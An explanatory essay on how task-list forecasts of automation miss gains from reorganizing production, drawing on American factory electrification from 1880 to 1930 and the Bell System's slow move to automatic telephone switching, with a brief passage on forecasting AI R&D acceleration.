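# When automation reorganizes work instead of replacing tasks, and what task lists miss

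## Replacing a task and reorganizing production

Most forecasts of automation start from a list of the tasks in a job. The forecaster judges which tasks a machine could do, estimates their share of the job, and adds up the results. Labor economists developed this method for computers and robots, and forecasters have since applied it to artificial intelligence, including to predict when AI will do the work of AI researchers. The method fits cases where a machine takes over one task and the work around it stays the same. But some technologies had their largest effects because the people who adopted them reorganized production.

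American factories went through both kinds of change when they switched from steam to electricity. In a steam-driven factory, an engine turned a line shaft, a long metal rod under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The first large electric motors, as Devine (1983) recounts in *From Shafts to Wires*, replaced only the engine, leaving the shaft, belts and pulleys in place and the machines in rows beneath them. By the 1920s, manufacturers commonly fitted each machine with its own motor, so they could remove the shaft and arrange the machines in the order in which work moved through the factory. Someone listing a factory's tasks in 1890 would have included turning the shaft, and could have priced a cheaper way to do it, but would have left out positioning the machines because the shaft already determined where they went.

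### Terms

A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, such as connecting a telephone call or writing test code for a program. A task list breaks a job or a production process into tasks as people do them when the list is written. Researchers most often use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of about 1,000 occupations. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 core studies, 16 of which drew on O*NET.

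Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that researchers judge a technology able to do or to speed up. It depends heavily on the threshold they choose. Putka and colleagues describe one test that counts a task as exposed if access to a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half. If three of a job's ten equally long tasks pass this test, the job is 30 percent exposed, but if those three tasks take exactly half as long, the worker saves only 15 percent of the day. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) also objects that exposure scores rate whether automation is feasible and leave out the economic, legal and social conditions that determine how likely and how fast adoption is.

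Task substitution happens when a machine takes over a listed task while the rest of the process stays the same. Reorganization changes which tasks exist, their order, how they are grouped into jobs, where people do them, or what the firm produces. Attaching a motor to the old shaft was task substitution, while changing the factory's layout was reorganization. Economists do not always distinguish the two terms. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues write of production "reorganising" whenever tasks pass from workers to machines because the machines have become cheaper. In the narrower sense that matters for judging forecasts, such a switch is still substitution, because the list of tasks has not changed.

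A task-substitution forecast, then, is one that adds up the effects of automating listed tasks and holds the process fixed.

### The cost-share rule

The arithmetic behind such a forecast is short:

saving in total cost = the task's share of total cost × the proportional saving on that task

If writing up test results makes up 10 percent of a medical laboratory's costs, and new software makes the write-up 40 percent cheaper, the laboratory saves 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, or 4 percent of its costs. For a test that used to cost $100, the write-up falls from $10 to $6 and the total falls to $96. If the software helps with several tasks, the forecaster does the same multiplication for each and adds the results.

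Under this rule, the savings can't exceed what the task costs now. Software that did the write-up for free would save only $10. Repeated improvements of the same percentage also save less each time. A second 40 percent improvement would cut the cost of the write-up from $6 to $3.60, a saving of only 2.5 percent of the new total. A forecaster who uses the rule will therefore expect modest effects from any technology that affects a small share of costs, however good the technology becomes.

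Economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result from growth accounting, to estimate AI's effect on gross domestic product from two numbers: the fraction of tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on those tasks. Acemoglu makes this estimate conditional on AI's effects coming from cost savings or productivity improvements at the task level. Most disagreement about the method is over whether that condition holds.

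In the laboratory, the condition assumes that the staff do the same tasks as before, that they do them in the same order, that they sell the same product, and that the change is small. The first three assumptions keep the other $90 of cost at $90. The fourth is needed because the rule uses cost shares from before the software arrived. Those shares may be a poor guide after a large change, because a laboratory that can write reports for almost nothing may start writing longer ones, or writing them for tests that never had them. The calculation would be right for a change of any size if the staff did exactly as much of everything as before, but that again assumes that nobody reorganizes.

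Task models of automation cover more than the forecasts built on them. In the models that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review, a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper, and needs all the tasks done to have anything to sell. A carmaker, for example, can't make up for missing brakes by welding the chassis. The models also allow for new tasks, which create work for people and can offset the work that machines take away. Forecasters have much more trouble including new tasks, because a list of present-day work leaves out tasks that nobody performs yet. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues know of no academic study that systematically tries to predict new occupations. A critic can therefore accept describing work as tasks and still object that these forecasts keep the list of tasks fixed.

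Electrification gives a rough idea of how large an error that step can cause. Devine puts the cost of driving a factory's machinery at less than a tenth of total production cost, and probably nearer a twentieth. By the cost-share rule, free power would have saved about 5 percent, and at most 10. Yet in 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor who had collected manufacturers' reports, told fellow engineers that factories with electric driving often produced 20 to 30 percent more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. That works out at 17 to 23 percent less labor and plant per unit of output. Crocker's figures may be too high, because they were the manufacturers' own estimates and owners who were pleased with their motors were presumably more likely to report. Even if the true gains were half as large, they would be well above the 5 percent that free power would probably have saved.

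### What reorganization does to the sum

Suppose the laboratory drops the write-up software and connects its instruments directly to the doctors' own records. Nobody writes up results any more, which saves the full $10. Nobody compares the typed report with the instrument's reading either, which saves another $5. The forecaster had reasonably left out this checking because no machine on the market could do it, but without a typed report it is no longer needed. Someone has to maintain the connection, which costs $2 a test. The total cost of a test falls to $87, a saving of 13 percent instead of the forecast 4 percent.

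New tasks can also make the saving smaller than forecast. If the laboratory had kept the write-up software and found that it made mistakes, the laboratory might have added a review of every report at $3 a test. The saving would then have been 1 percent.

Tasks that vanish or appear are the easiest changes to measure. Reordering tasks may save money without changing any item on the list, as when factory owners arranged their machines in the order of the work to reduce the carrying of material. How tasks are grouped into jobs also matters. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues mention bank tellers, who moved from handling cash to customer service, and radiologists, who moved from reading film to planning interventions. Both occupations kept their names, so a forecaster using an old description would be scoring a job that fewer and fewer people did.

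Work can also move to another place or another firm. Many American factories generated their own electricity before they began buying it from utilities. Generation then disappeared from the factories' task lists, but workers at the utilities still had to do it. A forecaster who counted the engine-room jobs as savings for the whole economy would have overestimated the savings.

Finally, the product itself may change, and then there may be no earlier task to compare with. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021) gives as examples the AI systems that were earning the most money when it came out. These were user interfaces and engines that match consumers with products, which had hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue but did not replace people at particular tasks. Shops had never employed people to re-sort a catalogue of millions of items for each customer,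 so an exposure score for shop assistants could have been accurate and still have missed this business. The evidence predates today's language models, which do take over many tasks that people used to perform. It therefore shows that task-based scores can miss a lot, but not how much they miss now.

Nurski (2024), in *AI at work*, makes the general objection that jobs, processes and organizations lie between a task and what happens to a worker. Firms also use AI to coordinate work and to choose whom to hire, which can change the quality of jobs and people's access to them even where the productive tasks stay the same. Nurski still considers the task list a good place to start. A forecaster can write the list down before the technology arrives, an advantage that its critics have trouble matching. Although the laboratory's direct connection is easy to describe afterwards, a forecaster might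 have guessed any of a dozen other arrangements beforehand.

### Four points on which a forecast can be wrong

A task-substitution forecast can be too high in one respect and too low in another, because it contains at least four predictions: how large the effect will be, when it will come, which work will change and how many people the work will still need.

Suppose for simplicity that all the laboratory's costs are wages at one rate. The forecaster predicted that costs and staff hours would both fall by 4 percent within a year, entirely from savings in the write-up. The laboratory actually took six years to connect its instruments. Each test then took 87 percent of the hours it used to, which made tests cheaper, and doctors ordered 20 percent more of them. Total hours therefore came to 0.87 × 1.20, or about 104 percent of the old figure.

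| Point | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Costs per test fall 4% | Costs per test fall 13% | Too low |
| Timing | Within one year | After six years | Too early |
| Which work changes | Write-up gets cheaper | Write-up and checking disappear; looking after the connection is new | Missed the checkers and the new task |
| People needed | 4% fewer hours | 4% more hours | Too low |

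The forecast of 4 percent looks too high after two years, when the laboratory has paid for half a connection and saved nothing, but far too low after ten.

The method helps least with timing. Exposure scores leave out adoption, and the standard task models compare the economy before and after a change without covering the transition, which can take many years. Electric motors first drove factory machinery in the 1880s, but machines did not usually have their own motors until after the First World War.

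The number of people a job employs after automation depends largely on how many of its tasks the machine takes. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which sharply reduced demand for operators, with a tool that does only the expense reports of academic economists. The economists would spend the time they saved on the rest of their work, so demand for them might fall only a little, or even rise. Employment also depends on how much customers buy. In the laboratory, hours per test fell by 13 percent, but an increase of about 15 percent in the number of tests offset this. Had doctors ordered only 5 percent more tests, the laboratory would have needed fewer staff than the forecaster expected, even with the same technology and task list.

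Errors in timing have an added consequence in AI research that they lack in a laboratory or a factory. Better AI can speed up the work of making better AI, so a mistaken forecast changes how long everyone else has to prepare. Governments and other institutions already take years to respond to a new technology, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that they may not respond faster as AI speeds up. In November 2026 the research group METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. As Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. A capability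 four years off at the old pace would arrive in about three years at the bottom of that range and in sixteen months at the top. Outsiders cannot fully retrace METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) rated as most informative.

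## Electric motors in factories, 1880 to 1930

American manufacturers probably first drove machines with electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. By 1929 motors provided more than three quarters of the capacity for driving machinery. Devine used trade journals and the proceedings of engineering societies to trace the change. The largest changes came when manufacturers divided the power among many motors.

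### From one shaft to many motors

The line shafts in a factory of the 1880s were about three inches thick and ran the full length of each floor. Belts led from them to shorter shafts alongside, and from there down to the rows of machines. The belts passed between floors through holes in the ceiling. Fire could spread through these holes, so owners often paid for enclosed belt towers. The shafting also left no room for overhead cranes, except on the floors where workers assembled large products.

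All the shafts turned from morning until night, even if only a few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft could stop a whole room, and a broken engine could stop the factory. Machine operators filled the oilers above the shafts every day, realigned the belts, and shortened them as they stretched. A large plant had thousands of oilers and thousands of feet of belting.

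The first manufacturers to electrify changed only what turned the shafts. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. The power came by wire from a dam upriver. A mill could now stand some distance from its water or coal, but the rows of machines, the holes in the ceiling, the oiling and the risk of the whole mill stopping remained.

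In 1891 H. C. Spaulding, a mechanical engineer, urged manufacturers to use electricity to distribute power within the plant. He proposed dividing the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, which engineers called group drive. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting in perhaps 40 separate shops. Short shafts could point in almost any direction, which gave architects more freedom. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to power with belts from a central shaft.

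Group drive let managers put machines for related operations in the same shop and switch off a shop that had no work. They no longer needed holes for belts between rooms, so they could keep production in fireproof rooms, and many of them paid lower insurance premiums. A broken shaft now stopped only one shop. But the machines in each group still stood along a shaft that someone had to oil.

With unit drive, each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Cranes could travel over any part of the floor. Roofs could be lighter because they no longer carried shafting, and some new buildings had skylights where the belts would have been. Nobody had to tighten belts or fill oilers, and oil and greasy dust no longer settled on the walls. Operators could change a machine's speed without leaving their work to shift a belt. If a motor failed, only one machine stopped. Managers could move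 a machine or add a department while the rest of the plant kept working. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor space.

Unit drive needed far more motor capacity than group drive. A group's machines rarely all needed full power at once, so a group motor only had to supply their average load plus a margin. A motor that drove one machine had to be big enough for that machine's heaviest work. Together these motors often had five to seven times the capacity of the single motor they replaced. In the 1890s most engineers therefore advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines. As late as 1926 an engineer at General Electric recommended group drive for many uses, although unit drive by then seemed to predominate in new installations.

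Nobody kept a count of factories by layout, so the dates for group and unit drive are estimates. The figures for horsepower are better. Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, a longer report from 1982, gives them alongside indexes of productivity:

| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machines | Output per man-hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
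|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 126.8 | 77.5 |
| 1899 | 4.8% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Output per man-hour grew by 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and by 3.1 percent a year afterwards. By 1919 motors already made up more than half of drive capacity, yet output per man-hour had risen only 12 percent in the previous ten years. It rose 72 percent in the next ten. A small part of the improvement came from a change in bookkeeping, because the work of generating power had moved from factories to utilities.

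### A forecast from the coal bill

Suppose a careful engineer in 1895 had wanted to forecast how much electricity would lower the cost of factory goods. Salesmen were promising manufacturers savings of 20 to 60 percent on their coal bills. Fuel made up between about 0.5 and 3 percent of the cost of production. The cost-share rule then gives, in the best case:

0.03 × 0.60 = 0.018, or 1.8 percent

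On goods that cost $100 to make, the manufacturer would save $1.80 at most. The smallest saving would be 10 cents, a fifth of a 50-cent fuel bill. Even the middle of this range was probably too high, since group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. At that rate, a factory with the highest fuel costs would have saved no more than 75 cents.

Even if the engineer had counted the engine, the belts and the hours that operators spent on oiling as well as the fuel, the forecast would have stayed under $10, the ceiling that the cost-share rule sets for free machine drive.

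By the same arithmetic, the engineer would have had little reason to recommend unit drive over group drive. Unit drive usually cost somewhat more to install, and its savings on energy, labor and materials often barely covered the difference. Devine describes its advantage in direct costs as slight.

Crocker's reports of 20 to 30 percent more output from the same plant and workers can't be compared directly with the forecast saving of 1.8 percent, which was for total cost, including materials. A factory that makes 30 percent more goods also uses about 30 percent more material. If materials were half of the $100, the other $50, for labor, plant and everything else, would fall to about $42 per unit with 20 percent more output and to about $38 with 30 percent more. The total saving would be $8 to $12, roughly five or six times the best case for the coal bill and about as much as if machine drive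 had become free.

These figures were manufacturers' own estimates, and there are other reasons to discount them. The people who advocated unit drive at meetings of technical societies were probably well ahead of ordinary practice. The promise about the coal bill comes from an engineer at the Crocker-Wheeler Electric Company, which sold electrical equipment. Judging by the company's name, Crocker also had a commercial interest in motors. Halving the reported gains would still leave a saving of between $4.50 and $6.50, more than twice the largest possible saving on coal.

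Buyers gave similar accounts. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts. He had no motors to sell, though he may have been defending a decision already made. In 1893 the owners of a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, accepted General Electric's bid, the most expensive they received. The company had proposed mounting seventeen motors on the ceiling, each driving a group of machines, which would keep the air cleaner, take up no floor space and avoid sparks in a room full of lint.

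Much of the gain from electric motors came from work that a list of a machine shop's tasks would have included, but an engineer would have had no reason to connect that work with a motor. A speaker at an engineers' meeting in 1895 said that workers often spent more time getting heavy pieces in and out of a machine than the machine spent cutting them. In the 1930s the economist Harry Jerome estimated that handling materials accounted for more than 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill. A motor that turned a shaft did none of this work, so anyone scoring tasks by what the motor could do would have scored handling at zero. Handling became cheaper because removing the shafts made room for cranes and let managers place each machine next to the one that did the next step. The speaker in 1895 did foresee the cranes, by thinking about the space that the belts took up.

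Some benefits would not have been on any task list. Firms in fast-growing industries complained that shafting got in the way whenever they wanted to expand. The historian E. B. Kapstein, whose work Devine cites, argues that this was the main reason the Scovill Manufacturing Company of Waterbury, Connecticut, switched to unit drive.

### Old plants and new machines

The gains took until the 1920s to show up in national figures, which is odd if they were so large. The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in a 1990 article that compared electric dynamos with computers, whose effect on productivity was then also hard to find. David (2000) restates the argument in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. A technology with uses throughout the economy needs new buildings, equipment, skills and forms of organization, and people usually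 take decades to put these in place. Manufacturers also put off adopting the technology until it improves, but much of the improvement comes from using it.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow adoption of electric motors before the 1920s largely to plants that had been designed for shafts and were still worth running. Suppose, for illustration, that an old plant makes a product for $90 in running costs, and a new electric plant would make it for $80 plus $15 per unit to pay for construction. The old plant's owner saves $5 a unit by keeping it, because its construction is already paid for. A firm with no plant must pay for construction either way, so it will choose the electric design. Efficient layouts would then spread mostly as firms built new factories, which they did in large numbers during the investment boom of the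 1920s.

Learning to use the motors took time as well. In 1901 toolmakers generally did not build machine tools that could connect directly to a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30 percent of their product lines, and an engineer, F. B. Duncan, was calling for a complete redesign of machine tools around the motor. A 1928 textbook still described only a trend toward such a redesign. Some utilities tried to speed up the process. Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend manufacturers motors and install them for free, and that its own engineers would work out how best to use them.

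David and Wright attribute the delay to electricity and labor prices as well as old plants. Electricity became much cheaper in real terms after about 1914 to 1917, as utilities built larger power stations and connected them over wider areas. Labor became more expensive around the same time. More than a million Europeans a year emigrated to the United States in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws stopped most of this immigration. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. Manufacturers therefore had a strong reason to use fewer hours of labor, regardless of how they powered their machines.

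This second cause makes it hard to say how much of the surge in the 1920s came from motors. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause, but cheap electricity and expensive labor both affected all of them. Evidence on capital helps separate the two, because higher wages alone would have led firms to buy more machinery for each unit of output. Instead, the ratio of capital to output fell in 15 of 17 industry groups during the decade, and output per unit of capital rose more in industries that electrified more. This fits with the savings on shafting, heavy buildings and idle machines that engineers had described, but the link to electrification is only a correlation across a small number of industries.

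### Cheap power near the dams

An industry's national average combines factories that could buy cheap electricity with factories that could not. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020, revised 2024) separates the two. It uses census figures for 142 industries in 134 urban areas, mostly at ten-year intervals from 1890 to 1940. In the early decades, utilities could not send power far at a reasonable price, and hydroelectric plants produced it much more cheaply than most others. The paper therefore treats a county as having access to cheap electricity if its center was within 70 kilometers of a large hydroelectric plant. It uses an industry's horsepower per unit of output in 1890, before factories had electrified, to measure how much that industry stood to gain from cheap electricity.

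They then compared the growth gap between industries that used a lot of power and those that used little, near dams and far from them. For example, in counties near a dam, output per worker might have grown by 30 percent in flour milling, which used a lot of power, and by 15 percent in a trade that used little. Far from any dam, the figures might have been 20 and 12 percent. The gap would be 15 points near dams and 8 points elsewhere, and the 7-point difference would be the estimated effect of cheap electricity. Counties near dams may have had better transport or faster-growing cities, but advantages that helped all industries equally cancel out, as does anything that helped flour milling equally everywhere.

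Fiszbein and colleagues found that by 1900, being near a hydroelectric plant already raised output per worker by about 4 percent more in an industry at the 75th percentile of power needs than in one at the 25th. The difference was about 11 percent by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. They found no such difference in 1880, before there was any electricity to buy. When they ignored location and compared industries across the country, the gains did not appear until 1930, which is close to the traditional story. They concluded that the price or lack of electricity was the main obstacle for manufacturers, and the need to reorganize was a much smaller one.

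Their evidence on reorganization supports this up to a point. Within about ten years of electricity's arrival, the industries that benefited most had more capital per worker, a smaller share of skilled craftsmen and a larger share of production workers. From 1910 they also employed people in a wider range of occupations. Much of the printing industry moved quickly to unit drive, and most of its power was electric by 1900.

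The result for 1900 is less secure than the one for 1920. The map of hydroelectric plants dates from 1912, and when the economists used a cruder list of plants that existed in 1900, the estimates became much noisier and showed gains only by 1920. They also had no information on factory layouts. Since most engineers in the 1890s thought unit drive suited only large machines, the gains by 1900 probably came mostly from cheaper power and group drive. Manufacturers could evidently benefit from motors without unit drive.

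Access to hydropower doesn't explain the productivity surge of the 1920s very well either. The advantage of being near a dam stopped growing in 1920, just as national productivity began to rise quickly. Whatever caused the surge must have helped factories far from the dams about as much as those close to them. Utilities were extending their networks in these years, so cheaper power could have contributed, but so could new factories and higher wages.

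### Factories in North Carolina

Most research on electrification uses totals for whole industries because the census returns from individual factories in this period no longer exist. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, instead uses reports from North Carolina's labor department, which listed factories individually. The reports cover 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. Five percent of the mills used electricity in 1905, and 83 percent did in 1926.

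Damron followed each mill over time and compared those that electrified with those that did not. This removes lasting differences between mills, such as a better site, but cannot rule out changes that coincided with electrification, such as a better manager. Output per worker rose by about 10 percent in the mills that electrified, with a margin of error from roughly 3 to 19 percent. The number of workers hardly changed. The mills also had 12 percent more horsepower and 7 percent more spindles per worker, but this explains little of the gain, because output was still about 9 percent higher after allowing for labor, spindles and horsepower.

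Damron attributes most of this remainder to better layouts, after testing some other explanations. Electrified mills were no more likely to run a night shift, and they did not get significantly more value from each pound of cotton, as they would have had they switched to finer products. But the reports do not describe any mill's layout, so the case rests on ruling out other explanations. Mills that ran entirely on electricity provide some further support, since they produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills with no electricity. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced only about 1 percent more, a difference that could easily be chance. However, this comparison is between different mills, and the best-run ones may have been more likely to convert completely.

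In mills that electrified, the highest wage paid to men rose by about 4.5 percent and the highest paid to women by about 3 percent, while the lowest wages did not change. Hiring a few well-paid electricians cannot fully explain these gains, because electricians would almost all have been men and women's highest wages rose too. Damron suggests that rearranged mills needed fewer unskilled workers to carry materials. This is plausible but remains a guess, because the records do not list occupations.

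In other industries, Damron could follow 1,140 plants from 1915 to 1920. Output per worker rose by about 25 percent in the plants that electrified, though this estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 6 to 46 percent. Average wages in those plants rose by about 17 percent. Workers' share of the value of output fell slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from no change.

The mills' decisions about when to electrify fit both explanations of the delay. Steam-powered mills were more likely to switch than water-powered mills, which already had cheap power. Larger mills switched sooner, probably because they could spread the fixed cost over more output. In the other industries, factories within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity, but those between 30 and 70 kilometers away were no more likely to use it than more distant ones. Factories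 owned by corporations were also more likely to have electrified than those owned by individuals, mostly because corporations had more capital.

The age of the mills also affected electrification. North Carolina's mills, most of them newer than New England's, bought 77 percent of their power as electricity in 1929, compared with 41 percent in Massachusetts. These figures leave out electricity that mills generated themselves, so the gap in electrification may have been smaller.

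### Where the forecast would have gone wrong

North Carolina's cotton mills give a better estimate of the error in the coal-bill forecast than Crocker's reports do, because Damron had records from both mills that electrified and mills that did not. If raw cotton was half of a mill's costs, 9 percent more output from the same labor and equipment would have saved about $4 on every $100. The engineer's best case was a saving of $1.80. On this evidence, the forecast was too low by a factor of two or more, and by more if plants in other industries gained as much as Damron's estimates suggest. It was probably not too low by a factor of ten or fifteen, which is the result of comparing 1.8 percent directly with 20 or 30 percent.

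The engineer would have correctly expected changes for the people who tended steam engines and for machine operators, who could stop oiling shafts and tightening belts. The engineer would have missed the effects on skilled craftsmen and on people who carried materials. Craftsmen's share of jobs fell in the industries and places that Fiszbein and colleagues studied. The researchers could not check what happened to carriers, because the census categories were too broad to separate laborers from machine operatives.

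The engineer would have had little evidence for predicting how many workers factories would need. The cotton mills that electrified kept about as many workers as before and produced more. Fiszbein and colleagues found that the effect on employment depended on the size of firms. Where the average firm had been small in 1890, cheap electricity increased both output and jobs. Where firms had been large, output per worker rose quickly but employment did not grow. The economists think large firms faced less competition and kept more of the saving as profit instead of cutting prices, but had no price data to test this. Total hours worked in manufacturing rose by 74 percent between 1899 and 1919. Over the next ten years they fell by 5 percent while output grew by 64 percent, partly because of electric motors and high wages.

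The engineer could have predicted the timing better, at least at first, by following the cost of power. In 1891 electricity was cheaper than steam for factories that needed little power but still more expensive for most large ones, so small users and factories near waterfalls could be expected to electrify first. The price and reach of electricity seem to be the main reasons so many factories did without motors before the First World War, but they do not explain why manufacturers who had motors kept their shafts for another ten or twenty years. Old buildings and machine tools designed for belts explain that better. The time managers needed to learn new ways of organizing a factory may also have mattered, but neither Damron nor Fiszbein and colleagues could measure it.

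New mills had no investment in an old building to protect, and nearly all those that opened in North Carolina after 1915 used electricity from the start. Of the 136 that opened after 1919, 19 did not use it. Three of those 19 had moved into an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity.

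## Automatic telephone switching, 1889 to 1978

Connecting a telephone call was a much narrower task than powering a factory, but American telephone companies took even longer to automate it than manufacturers took to electrify. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to connect calls in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone service through regional companies called the Bell System, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It closed its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) used company archives, newspapers and census records to investigate why the change took almost ninety years.

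In a manual exchange, a lamp on the switchboard lit up when a customer lifted the receiver. An operator plugged a cord into that customer's line, asked for the number and usually passed the call to a second operator, who completed the connection. At busy times the first operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and the second 800 to 1,000. By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and more than half of its workers were operators, nearly all of them women. In an automatic exchange, customers dialed the number themselves. The dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange to the right line.

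### The forecast of 1940

The share of Bell telephones with dial service rose from 32 percent in 1930 to 60 percent in 1940. Newspapers reported the lost jobs in town after town, and Congress held hearings where AT&T executives faced representatives of the operators' union. In April 1940, Rose Sullivan warned in testimony for the Temporary National Economic Committee's *Investigation of concentration of economic power* that telephone service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized" within a few years.

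Sullivan was right about the direction but decades too early. Even at the 1930s pace of 2.8 percentage points a year, dial service would not have reached every Bell telephone until about 1954, and it actually took until 1978. Wartime restrictions on copper stopped almost all new installations for a few years, but Feigenbaum and Gross consider the war and the Depression too short to explain the delay. Sullivan's prediction may have been more of a warning than a calculation. But anyone scoring an operator's tasks in 1940 would have had good reason to agree with it, because machines already connected local calls for most Bell customers.

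### What depended on the operators

Engineering problems caused part of the delay before 1919. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it saved little money and gave no better service than operators. The company's engineers didn't match the operators' speed and accuracy until the late 1910s. But Feigenbaum and Gross argue that good equipment alone would not have been enough, because AT&T had designed nearly everything else on the assumption that an operator would answer.

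Telephone numbers are a clear example. In a large city, a number consisted of an exchange name and four digits, such as Pennsylvania 5280. A customer could say this to an operator but could not dial it on a dial that had only digits. AT&T put letters beside the digits, had customers dial the first three letters of the name, P-E-N, before the four digits, and printed new directories with those letters in capitals. Gherardi and Charlesworth (1920) wrote in *Machine Switching for the Bell System* that nobody knew a satisfactory way to number telephones for machine switching in the largest cities until AT&T's experts developed this system. They were senior AT&T engineers praising their own company's work, but Feigenbaum and Gross also think that dial service might have been impossible without the system.

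AT&T tried automating only the connections. In three exchanges in Newark, New Jersey, customers still told an operator the number, and the operator entered it on keys that controlled the new machinery. This was a good way to test the equipment because customers could place calls as before, but an operator still had to answer every call. To save that labor, AT&T had to get customers to dial. The regional companies gave demonstrations and ran announcements in newspapers, on the radio and before films. Some customers were upset at having to do the operator's work.

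New York had nearly a million telephones and about ninety exchanges in 1920. AT&T could not convert them all at once, so manual and automatic exchanges had to work together for years. When a customer dialed a number that belonged to a manual exchange, an indicator displayed the number to an operator there, who made the connection. For calls from manual to automatic exchanges, operators used numbered keys. These tasks were new and existed only because part of the network was automatic.

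Operators had also timed calls, written billing tickets, looked up numbers, called the police and helped callers who had trouble getting through. The companies had to find other ways to do these jobs. They also needed new accounting methods, because equipment was a fixed cost and operators' wages were not, and they could change their prices only with regulators' approval. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) puts the preparation for a typical exchange at two to three years. Technicians then cut the old wires and connected the new equipment in a few minutes, usually at midnight on a Saturday.

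Feigenbaum and Gross think connecting calls was hard to automate more because of its links to the rest of the business than because operators did several other things in the same job. The companies managed to separate those other tasks and give them to other workers. The evidence for the links comes from company records, which document what AT&T changed but not how many years each change added.

### A model of an integral task

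Feigenbaum and Gross call a task integral if it interacts with every other activity in production. Connecting calls nearly fit this definition, and Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that a shared source of power on a production line might be another example. In their model, each of a firm's several activities combines its own task with the shared, integral task. Automating either task lowers the activity's cost, and so does using the same technology for both, whether manual or automatic.

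Suppose that automating a task saves 10 cents and that having both tasks on the same technology saves 15 cents. If an activity costs 85 cents when both tasks are manual, then:

- automating only the integral task raises the cost to 90 cents, because the firm saves 10 cents and loses 15;
- automating both tasks lowers the cost to 65 cents, because the firm saves 10 cents twice and keeps the 15.

A forecaster who counted only the saving on the integral task would predict a cost of 75 cents. The actual cost would be higher than that if the firm changed nothing else, and lower if it changed everything.

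However, changing everything is expensive. A firm with ten activities has to pay for eleven changes, so it may sensibly stay manual until the machines improve or its market grows, and then change the whole system. AT&T built equipment that let manual and automatic exchanges work together, which in the model's terms reduced the loss from mixing technologies. Feigenbaum and Gross did not estimate how large that loss was for AT&T. Their model therefore explains why waiting could have made sense, but not how much of the delay this accounts for.

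### How the workforce changed

To find out when cities changed to dial service, Feigenbaum and Gross had assistants search through more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They then compared 261 cities of up to 100,000 people that changed before the 1940 census with about 2,600 that did not. Cities of this size usually converted all their telephones at once. Converted into percentages, their estimates of the effect on telephone industry jobs are:

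| Group | Change after dial service began |
|---|---|
| Female operators | −36% |
| Female operators aged 16 to 25 | −41% |
| Female operators aged 26 and over | −28% |
| Female clerks | +11% |
| Male electricians | −10% |
| Male electrical engineers | +14% |
| Male mechanics | +7% |
| Managers | +9% |
| All telephone workers | −23% |

Feigenbaum and Gross describe the fall in operators as nearly 50 percent, but their estimate works out at 36 percent. Their paper *Answering the Call of Automation* reports a fall of 50 to 80 percent among women aged 16 to 25. That analysis gives larger cities more weight, which may explain some of the difference.

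The occupations that grew were small, so they replaced only a minority of the lost jobs. Clerks probably took over some of the operators' remaining work. Feigenbaum and Gross read the shift from electricians to engineers as a sign that the companies needed people to set up new systems as well as repair equipment. This is weaker evidence of reorganization than the company's records, because an exchange that simply swapped operators for machines would also have needed more technical staff.

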